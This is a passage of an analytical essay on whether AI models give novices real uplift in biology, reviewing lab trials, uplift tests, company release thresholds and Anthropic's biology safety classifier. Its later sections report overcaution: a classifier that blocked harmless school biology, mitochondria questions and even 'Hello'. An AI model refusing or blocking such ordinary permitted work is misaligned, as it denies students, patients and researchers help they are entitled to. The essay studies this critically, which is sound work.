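| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Every interval includes zero, so none of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture (growing cells) came closest, with success rates of 68.8% and 55.3% and a P value of 0.059. This result is suggestive at best, because Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, and did not correct for testing several tasks. If AI had no effect on the last four tasks and their results were independent, the chance of at least one P value this low would be about 22% (1 − 0.941⁴).

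The benefit of AI looks firmer among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, of whom 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without (P = 0.025). But excluding the others weakens randomization's protection against bias, because the people who keep coming may differ between the groups. Attendance was almost identical in the two groups, so the bias is probably small.

Over about 53 days, people with AI also averaged about six fewer days without success at cell culture (P = 0.02). Someone who never succeeded counts for the full period, so part of this difference reflects the larger number of successes rather than faster work by those who succeeded.

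Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, so if 10% of novices would manage a task without AI, about 14% would manage it with AI. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which means that, given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range.

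Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%, and an improvement of more than 2.6 times is unlikely. This is probably the best single summary of the trial, though Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The model's assumptions also matter more than usual, because it pools tasks, so its estimates for hard tasks, which have sparse results, are based partly on the richer results for easy ones.

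The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, all but the last step of assembling DNA. These leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. Still, they suggest that AI helped people begin tasks they might otherwise have put off or abandoned.

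### Reading the trial for benefit

Hong and colleagues designed the trial with misuse in mind, but most of what participants learned has ordinary uses. Students and technicians grow cells to study cancer or test medicines. If the 13.6-point difference is real, AI produced about one extra success for every seven or eight novices who had it. In a class of 30, that would mean about four more students succeeding. The uncertainty is large here too, ranging from one extra success for every four novices to slightly fewer successes with AI than without it.

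The benefit for amateurs is less direct. Work with human cells usually requires a BSL-2 laboratory, and few community labs allow it, so the result applies more naturally to trainees in hospitals or universities. Participants also had free materials and a fully equipped lab, which amateurs often lack.

The rule against asking for help probably matters even more. Someone at a community lab can ask the person at the next bench, so AI might add less there than it did in the trial. A hobbyist working alone is closer to the trial's control group, but can still post a question on a forum, which the participants could not do.

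Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach the movements better than reading a description. The ranking slightly disadvantages AI because participants with access to it could split their votes among several models, while YouTube had no close rival. Those participants also used AI more than any single website.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so general discouragement is a poor explanation for the difference. The reason may be that only the group with AI had to deal with its wrong answers.

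Heavy users of AI did no better at cell culture than light users. Extra use may bring little benefit, but people who are stuck also tend to ask more questions, which could hide a benefit. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, even though a picture of unhealthy cells might have given a model more information than a beginner's description. Scores on a puzzle test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success better than AI use did. The trial found no sign that AI narrowed the gap between high and low scorers on that test, but it was too small to rule this out.

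Hong and colleagues judged success by whether people produced living cells, correct DNA or an accurate measurement. They did not report whether people with AI worked more safely, had fewer spills or made better decisions about hazards. Successful cell culture requires clean technique, but this mainly prevents contamination of the cells, and biosafety must also protect the person handling them. Safety officers watched everyone, so a future trial could record accidents and near misses with little extra work.

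The trial also didn't measure what participants understood or retained. Someone who follows a chatbot's instructions may grow healthy cells without knowing why each step matters, and then be unable to repeat the work alone. Data collection ended on the last day in the lab, so nobody knows what participants could still do a month later. Understanding and retention are much of the value for a student or community lab member, though they would hardly matter to someone planning a single act of harm. A trial that counts only finished products could therefore overstate or understate how well AI teaches.

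### Ten people at Los Alamos

Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico had already run a similar trial on a small scale. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five had the internet and o1, an OpenAI model, and the other five had only the internet. The work took about three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

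Three of the five people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After the second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished. A laboratory test then confirmed proinsulin in three samples from the AI group and two from the other group.

These results don't establish whether AI helped. There were only five confirmed successes, so one group had to have at least three, and if AI had no effect, that would be the AI group half the time. The gap was wider at the first attempt, with three successes against one, but a gap at least that large in favour of AI would still occur about 26% of the time if AI had no effect. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate of both groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the trial a pilot study and say it was too small for statistical significance.

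Its advantage was that observers could watch each person closely. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. People found the voice and video distracting and went back to reading text. The model in the final study largely avoided the red-button mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, argues that most discussion of AI in biology treats uplift as a test score and so overlooks what happens when someone tries to do the work.

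Random assignment balances differences in ability and motivation if the groups are large enough. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that, because people vary so much in these ways, uplift studies should aim for rich description and give up formal significance tests. The Massachusetts trial's results made very large effects unlikely. But finding out why the effect was small took a close reading of what participants had asked and done, so statistical tests and rich description work best together.

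Los Alamos National Laboratory presents the study as relevant to both beneficial and malicious uses. The paper suggests that models might refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment, but this safeguard against misuse could also hinder beneficial work. Community labs bought much of their equipment second-hand, and a newcomer with an old machine and no manual may need those instructions. A refusal would also withhold advice on using the machine safely.

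### Wrong advice from 2025 models

Part of the Massachusetts result came from bad advice. SecureBio and RAND, two organisations that study biological risks from AI, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, and Rodriguez and colleagues published the findings in November 2026. They looked closely at the DNA task, the only one where the AI group did worse. The task starts with choosing the right materials and method, a step that a person can do entirely at a computer and that AI ought to help with.

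The original data overstated how many people in the AI group had chosen the right materials. It counted 56, of whom only 12 completed the task, which made poor bench skill look like the main obstacle. Many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of them correct, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. By the final attempt, 27 people were using the wrong materials and four more had the right materials but the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, even with good bench skills.

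The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as an upper figure, since nobody can know how the other people would have done with better advice. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful or capable to begin with.

But if all 60 people who requested any materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32%, compared with the 18% who did so without AI. This is an optimistic guess, but it shows how a model's mistakes in choosing materials could have hidden a sizeable benefit.

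In the control group, which had no AI, 82% also failed the DNA task, so bad AI advice can't explain all the failures. Novices evidently struggled to choose the right materials, to do the bench work, or both, and the 2025 models did little to help.

Newer models avoid several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. The second improvement should help beginners most, because they often don't know what details to include. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials could find greater uplift, which seems likely for legitimate learners as much as for anyone else. Still, testing new models on old questions can't show what people would do with the answers in a laboratory.

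### Whether hands-on skill is a lasting barrier

Much of the argument about this trial concerns tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down or teach because it comes from experience. For example, a cook may be able to tell by touch when dough is ready. If biology depends heavily on tacit knowledge, written advice from AI will be of limited help to novices, whether they want to do useful research or cause harm.

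In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at SecureBio argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to carry out a whole procedure in the right order, and years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so policymakers shouldn't count on inexperience for protection.

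They argue that the basics are easy, citing the 131,500 biology degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022, the thousands of students in iGEM and teenagers who have edited bacteria at home. But most of these people had teachers, and iGEM teams have a supervisor and a university laboratory. Their success shows that people can learn the skills with a teacher, but it is weaker evidence that people can learn them alone.

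The trial tested whether novices could learn laboratory work on their own, and its results partly support each side. More than half of the control group learned to grow human cells in eight weeks with no teacher and no AI, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because laboratories traditionally teach the technique in person. Jia and colleagues therefore seem to be right about at least one basic skill. But doing several things correctly was much harder than learning any one of them. About 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks in 156 hours of laboratory time, even though Hong and colleagues had supplied the equipment and simplified some of the work.

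That obstacle did not affect everyone equally. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus particle, only 2% or 3% of each group would have managed both, but 5% to 7% managed both and grew cells as well. The same able or persistent people tended to succeed repeatedly. Sandberg and Nelson's model of weak and powerful actors treats the steps of a project as independent, which will understate how many people complete them all when some are more able or persistent than others. In legitimate projects too, the average novice may gain little from AI while a few talented ones get a long way.

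The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still treats practical skill as a serious barrier. According to a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, professional researchers use AI heavily, but even they seem to get less help from it in the laboratory.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), another University of Virginia commentary, compares the trial with the computer-based study in which AI made novices about four times as accurate. It concludes that the mental barriers to dangerous biology are breaking down faster than the physical ones. This is plausible. The two studies show that AI helped more with questions on a screen than with work at a bench, but they don't show how fast either barrier is falling, because each measured a single moment and they used different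 people and tasks.

The commentary also points out that a novice might have AI design an experiment and pay a remote laboratory to carry it out. Neither study tested this arrangement. It could help amateurs who have no lab of their own, and the remote laboratory's staff could ask what an order was for.

### Evidence since the trial

The British government's AI Security Institute appears to have reached a more dramatic conclusion, quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". That finding doesn't measure uplift without a comparison to novices working without AI. In Massachusetts, 55% of novices succeeded at growing cells with no AI. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it hopes to release more results from its laboratory studies. Until it does, outsiders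 can't tell how much of the success was due to AI.

For written work, the institute does report that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable experimental plan, compared with people using the internet alone. Transformer describes this as "almost five times more likely", a common confusion of odds with probability. If 10% of the control group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% succeeded with AI, or 3.4 times as many. If half had succeeded, it would mean about 82%, or 1.6 times as many.

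Some newer tests measure how well models handle laboratory problems, but not whether the models help anyone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 tasks in November 2026 in which AI agents interpret raw data from routine laboratory work. A model that did this well would be useful to a beginner with a failed experiment and an unclear image. But the 2025 models did very well on written biology tests, and their scores were a poor guide to what novices achieved with them.

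Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial using 2026 models by early December, although METR recommends running one about every six months. After Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the 2025 results, the forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how much the older models had got wrong. Even if 7% is right, a trial of 153 people could not reliably distinguish it from the 5% in 2025.

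## Uplift tests on computer tasks and what they leave out

Novices have gained far more from AI on written biology questions than in laboratory work. The main evidence comes from a February 2026 study by SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models. AI companies run related tests before they release a model and use the results in deciding how much biology help the public gets. In nearly all of these tests, better performance counts as a sign of danger, even on work that an honest amateur might want to do.

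### Fifty-seven novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people who reported little or no experience with complex biology experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. These ten answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single long task, with or without AI. The study used eight sets of questions, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People with AI could compare answers from several leading models of mid-2025.

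Zhang and colleagues report that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times. Their headline result is higher, at 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), probably because it is a ratio of odds. They give an odds-ratio interval for it, and multiplying the odds for a 5% chance by 4.16 gives a chance of about 18%. The gain is large on either measure, but people with AI still got most answers wrong.

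Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On a virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%. Experts scored higher in molecular biology, 32.5% to 25.3%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The study didn't measure how well they would have done with a chatbot.

The models often did better without the novices. The best model working alone scored 49.2% in molecular biology, almost twice the score of novices with AI. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, but those who deferred more tended to score higher. Deferring makes sense on a test where the models outperform you, but it is a poor habit for someone learning biology. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, participants with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. However,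 a few participants had found some of those questions online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that set early.

Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. The questions were difficult, and people would presumably do better on everyday ones. Still, an amateur who is certain and wrong about a hazard is less likely to ask anyone else.

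Zhang and colleagues say that 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, but this figure counts everyone who gave no indication of difficulty, which could include people who met a refusal and didn't mention it. They also suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a refusal prompts people to look elsewhere. Such answers would be worse than a refusal for legitimate users, who might act on them in a laboratory.

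### Why AI helped less at the bench

In the Massachusetts laboratory trial, AI multiplied a novice's success rate on a typical task by an estimated 1.42, and an effect above 2.62 was unlikely. If AI had multiplied the odds of success by 4.16 there, a 10% success rate would have more than tripled, to about 32%. The difference between the two studies is therefore probably real, although they used different people and tasks.

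One reason is that a test question requires only an answer, which the models could often supply, while in a laboratory a correct answer is just the start of the work. Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory, because someone who chooses the wrong materials at the start of an experiment can do every later step well and still fail, whereas a wrong answer on a test loses one mark.

AI also helps less when people already have the right information. On the study's long virology tasks, novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given participants the key scientific paper, so they had to interpret it but not find it. The result is shaky because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. But it fits the idea that much of AI's value on the other task sets came from finding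 information. A community lab member whose mentor has already provided the right instructions may also gain little from AI.

### How companies test models before release

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card describing how it tested the model and what safeguards it added. Anthropic does much of its biology testing on a "helpful-only" version with the safeguards removed, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

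Anthropic's earlier tests included small controlled trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources and another also had Claude. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it reviewed, although OpenAI had run one with GPT-4 in early 2024. Partly because of these trials, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 crossed its risk threshold, and it released the model in 2025 under stricter safeguards. Acting on that uncertainty was reasonable, because trials this small can reliably detect only large differences.

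The September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 relies more on expert opinion. Specialists worked with the model on harmful scenarios, then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. According to Anthropic, no expert has yet given any model a 4.

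These scores are judgments of uplift, because nobody did the same work without the model for comparison. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that so much of Anthropic's conclusion may depend on fewer than ten experts. The chemistry ratings support this objection, because replacing one of the three people could completely change the overall result.

Automated tests involve no human participants. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on a multiple-choice virology test, compared with 0.221 for experts. Small differences between models on this test mean little. Two models switched order when Anthropic updated the test's software, with Opus 5 falling from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rising from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic plans to retire another automated test because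 it doubts that a good score means a design would work in reality.

### Thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

Anthropic compares all this evidence with two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon of this kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it says this is hard to establish with full confidence. Its safeguards include safety classifiers, controls on who is exempt from them, payments to people who report weaknesses, and protection against theft of the model.

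Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. The model rarely has new ideas, shows poor strategic judgment and makes mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. Yet Anthropic restricts the model's help with dual-use research biology because the model's abilities are advanced. It introduced these expanded safeguards with Mythos 5 in June. In that model's card, Anthropic called the CB-2 decision "much less clear" than before and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced malicious actors. Anthropic applied the same restrictions to Opus 5.5 in September.

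Anthropic introduced the restrictions most likely to affect an amateur with an advanced but harmless project as it grew less sure what its models could do for well-resourced teams. These restrictions apply by default to everyone who uses the public models, including hobbyists working alone with hardly any resources.

The decisions also involve a lot of discretion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that its November model doesn't reach CB-2, but asks the company to explain what score would have changed its mind. The definition has also changed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons.

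Similarly, the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline makes uplift look larger than a comparison with today's alternatives would, so a 2026 model could count as providing a great deal of uplift even if it adds nothing to what its competitors offer.

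Reaching a threshold doesn't necessarily prevent a model's release. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and the company still released it widely. In practice, the biology thresholds mostly determine which requests the public version of a model will refuse.

### When better biology counts as danger

In December 2025, OpenAI published *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab*. GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine method for copying DNA, and scientists at Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, carried them out and reported the results to the model. After several rounds, the method was 79 times as efficient. OpenAI presented this as a sign that AI could speed up science and said the work would also inform its assessments of biological risk.

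Zhang and colleagues treat the same kind of ability as a risk, because AI's strength in planning DNA cloning, as this copying is called, could remove obstacles for a novice trying to make a weapon. Both views are fair, since cloning is a basic technique that biologists use for almost everything. OpenAI's own safety tests also measure skills that can be used for good or harm. In one test, models have to work out what went wrong with common laboratory procedures. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8%, compared with 54% for experts. A hobbyist with a failed experiment needs this kind of help, but a higher score is a reason for concern in a safety assessment.

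The 79-fold figure shouldn't count as a measure of lay benefit either. The study tested a model working with professional scientists, and had no comparison group trying to improve the method without AI. Making one step more efficient also doesn't speed up a whole project by the same amount. If that step takes two days of a 30-day project, making it instantaneous would save less than 7% of the time. An amateur who already gets enough DNA from the ordinary method would gain nothing from a more efficient one.

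Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 treats skill in biological design as both a risk and an advance. Its risk chapter uses an RNA design test, with 57 human participants for comparison, to judge how close the model is to CB-2, and its capabilities summary lists protein design among the advances in the life sciences. Similarly, Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), credits the models with speeding up the development of new therapies and also explains why the public version has safeguards.

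The clearest case is an exercise that Anthropic calls "beneficial". Each of five teams paired PhD biologists with specialists in using AI and had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, while the other three had general microbiologists. The first two scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their submissions from the others. Anthropic concludes that the model largely closed the gap in expertise.

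Five teams are too few to establish that specialist knowledge made a difference. Even if it made none, the two specialist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in ten, so no ranking could have settled the question. All the teams also had the model, so the exercise compared kinds of biologist and didn't measure uplift. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without AI, but nobody tried to do it without AI.

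Anthropic appears to have run a larger exercise of this kind for Mythos 5.2, with one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare earths. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from the card, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If that is roughly right, the model saves legitimate researchers a lot of time. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so much of the time was saved on plans that might not have worked.

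### What the tests count as a benefit

None of these tests was designed to recruit amateurs, and none of the formal thresholds accounts for benefits. The table covers the main tests.

| Test | Who took part | Did it score a legitimate task? | Could a gain favour release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students | No | No |
| OpenAI's cloning study, 2025 | GPT-5, with professionals doing the lab work | Yes | Only informally, as a sign of scientific value |
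| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Partly, through general biology questions | No |
| Anthropic's expert ratings, September 2026 | Specialists in biology and chemistry | No | No |
| Anthropic's crop exercise, September 2026 | Biologists with PhDs and AI specialists | Yes | No, success was evidence of risk |

For the Massachusetts laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues also chose a useful task, growing cells, to study misuse. Some participants in that trial and in the computer study may have been amateurs, but neither study reported their results separately.

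Companies do measure how often their models refuse harmless requests, which is one way safeguards can hinder legitimate users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* says that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer of these requests than its predecessor while also handling unsafe ones better. Refusal rates measure how often people get an answer, but not whether the answer helped them learn something or complete an experiment.

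Risk tests also often use a model without safeguards, while lay people get a version with them, so a large gain found in testing may never reach the public. To find out what amateurs gain, a company would have to test the product they can use.

Because these tests don't measure benefits, a trial that finds little uplift is also easy to misread. If AI barely helps novices do laboratory work, that is reassuring about misuse, but beginners also lose little when the help is blocked. If it helps them a lot, both the danger and the loss from blocking it are greater. An uplift score isn't enough to decide how much access people should have, because that also depends on how many of them have good uses for the help and how bad the worst use would be.

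### Whether to test novices or experts

Some biosecurity writers argue that novices are the wrong people to test. Experts know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so they will benefit from a better model first. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding at something dangerous, experts may have been able to do it for a long time, in which case a threshold based on novices would be crossed too late to serve as a warning. People who have used biological or chemical weapons also tended to have training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters worked in an army laboratory.

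There is some evidence that AI models help experts more than amateurs. In OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, access to the model raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by only 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In Anthropic's September tests, users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) shows that the people the company reported blocking that month were scientists.

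One counterargument is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause a biological disaster, whatever their training. In a country with 300 million novices and 200,000 biologists with PhDs, an average of 300 novices and 0.2 experts would try. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely as a novice to succeed for the two groups to pose an equal threat.

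Experts can benefit from AI first and novices can still become the larger problem later. Suppose, as with the amateurs and the state programme, that a project has five steps, and that novices have a 20% chance of completing each one while experts have a 90% chance. An expert is then about 1,800 times as likely to finish. If novices outnumber experts by a similar factor and are just as likely to intend harm, the two groups are about equally dangerous. But if AI raised the novices' chance at each step to 30% and did nothing for the experts, novices would account for roughly six times as much of the danger as experts. These numbers are invented, and training may affect intent, but the example shows why a company has good reason to test both groups.

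People with some biological training, such as biology graduates or longstanding members of community labs, get the least attention. Nobody seems to have published a controlled laboratory trial of AI help for them. They know enough to spot some of a model's mistakes but often lack a colleague to ask, so they could plausibly gain more than novices or experts.

If experts are the main concern, blocking basic questions from the public does little good, and companies should look harder at trained users, including those with respectable employers. Beginners would get more help, but the many amateurs with science degrees might face more questions. If novices are the main concern, broad restrictions on public models make more sense. Beginners lose most under these restrictions, and a trained amateur could reasonably ask for an exemption. Anthropic currently lets organisations apply for the less restricted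 model, an arrangement that does not fully match either position. It treats a hobbyist with a doctorate but no organisation like a beginner, but may give access to a beginner at an approved company.

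## When a public model blocks biology questions

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as its most capable public model, but a safety classifier sent most questions about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic told users whenever this happened and argued that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal. Two months later, the company loosened the restriction for health questions and schoolwork but kept it for research.

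At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback. Most sessions were presumably not about biology, so this average is a poor measure of how often fallback affected people who wanted help with biology. If 4% of sessions had concerned biology and all of them had fallen back, the company could have reported the same figure.

### Giraffes, mitochondria and "Hello"

An outside tester, seconds0, soon measured the blocks by subject in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, using 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, 15 in each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, whereas the Fable 5 classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It also blocked 11 of 15 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy or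 econometrics.

seconds0 stresses that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology. That difference could be luck, because if it treated the two subjects alike, a gap this large in that direction would still turn up about 5% of the time. The high rate for school biology is firmer. If the 15 questions were typical, the true rate was probably at least 82%, since at any lower rate there would be less than about a 5% chance of seeing all 15 blocked.

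Other users had similar trouble. According to Silicon Canals, journalists at The Verge and Business Insider found that Fable 5 handed off questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and the basic mechanisms of cancer. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported being blocked in sessions where the only message was "Hello". The software engineer Addy Osmani thought the safeguards' intent was reasonable, but lost access to Fable while building a statistics calculator for clinical trials. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

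In the "Hello" case, the classifiers probably reacted to other text the model had read. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A disease modeller's computer would be full of text about disease. A hobbyist who keeps lab notes in the same folder as other work could have the same problem.

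A student who asked Fable 5 about mitochondria and got an answer from Opus 4.8 lost very little, because either model can explain mitochondria. The interruption was often the bigger problem. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. In seconds0's test, which used Anthropic's coding tool, a block produced an error message instead of an answer. In the ordinary chat application, the conversation continues with Opus until the user switches back.

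A wrongly blocked question can also cost the user money. Where Anthropic charges by the amount of text, it bills for a request that the biology classifier blocks, even if Fable hasn't begun to answer, and bills separately for the answer from Opus. Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the fewest wrongful refusals.

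### The classifier's rules and its safety margin

Anthropic trains the biology classifier using a set of written rules, which it calls a constitution, that define which topics to block and which to allow. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then generated new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still blocked harmful and dual-use requests.

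Anthropic also builds in a safety margin. Biology requests range from plainly harmless, through dual-use research, to plainly harmful. If the classifier's boundary sat exactly where dual-use research begins, small errors would let some dual-use requests through. The company therefore sets the boundary further towards the harmless end, knowing that the classifier will block some requests that are very likely innocent. At launch the margin covered nearly all of biology. The August update narrowed it but did not remove it.

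In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the figure more narrowly, as an 85% fall in blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The difference matters because an 85% overall fall doesn't show that more advanced questions are blocked less often. If the classifier blocked 100 harmless requests at launch, 90 about health or schoolwork and 10 about research, letting through 85 of the 90 and none of the 10 would cut fallbacks by 85%.

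A percentage reduction also doesn't show how many blocks remain. If the classifier stopped nearly every elementary question at launch, as the outside test suggests, an 85% reduction would leave about one in seven still blocked, enough for a student with a long list of revision questions to notice.

### Which lay users the update served

The update mainly helped patients and students. Anthropic's examples of questions Fable 5 would now answer cover lab results, symptoms and school biology. Doctors and nurses also get more help with clinical work. The update allows questions like those Lauren Bannon asked ChatGPT.

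Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and the help page also lists drug design. It warns that Fable 5 and 5.1 are unsuitable for professional biology research. The same limits apply to amateurs who do similar work. Choosing targets for a dog's cancer vaccine, as Paul Conyngham did, would probably count as drug or molecular design, and so would creating new proteins for fun, as Foldit players do.

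Questions from community lab members are harder to classify. A member might ask a textbook question about why bacteria take up a new gene, then ask why last night's attempt failed. The second question sounds more like research, although the experiment may be a standard classroom exercise. Anthropic's public descriptions don't make clear how such a question is classified.

For several months, the fallback made these limits less restrictive. Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with the newer Opus 5 as the model that answers blocked biology questions. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that biology questions put directly to Opus 5 don't fall back to another model, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in that field. An amateur with an advanced question could therefore still get substantial help, though not from the best model. How much worse the help was depends on the question, and nobody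 seems to have measured it for amateurs.

Little had changed by December 2026. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2, released in November, still has strong biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives Fable 5.2 a score of 74.6% on a broad test of scientific research tasks, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, the version for approved organisations. The small gap suggests that users of the public model lose almost nothing across science as a whole. For protein design, the page lists a score only for Mythos. Figures on how often Fable 5.2 wrongly refuses biology questions are hard to find.

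A topic-by-topic account of what OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra will answer is also hard to find. The model refused some virology questions in SecureBio's testing, and SecureBio left those out of its score. OpenAI has reported fewer unnecessary refusals for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but that result covers all subjects together and may not hold for biology. OpenAI has been cautious about biology since at least GPT-5 in 2025, when it applied its stricter biology safeguards without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

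### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic explains that to avoid blocking so many harmless requests, it would have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier, which would also have delayed access for people who wanted help with programming or writing. It judged that temporarily frustrating biology users was better than risking a catastrophe.

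Anthropic's older classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company had become less willing to rely on them because newer models could do more scientific work and because it was more worried about well-resourced groups. It cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. Like Pannu and colleagues, Anthropic stresses that a virus can spread far beyond its first target.

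This reasoning supports strict limits on advanced research more than it supports blocking questions about giraffes, since a state weapons programme doesn't need help with natural selection. Anthropic's defence of the broadest blocks rests on timing, because a crude classifier was ready in June and a better one wasn't. That is a fair reason for a temporary measure, though not for keeping such blocks indefinitely, and the company replaced the crude classifier within two months.

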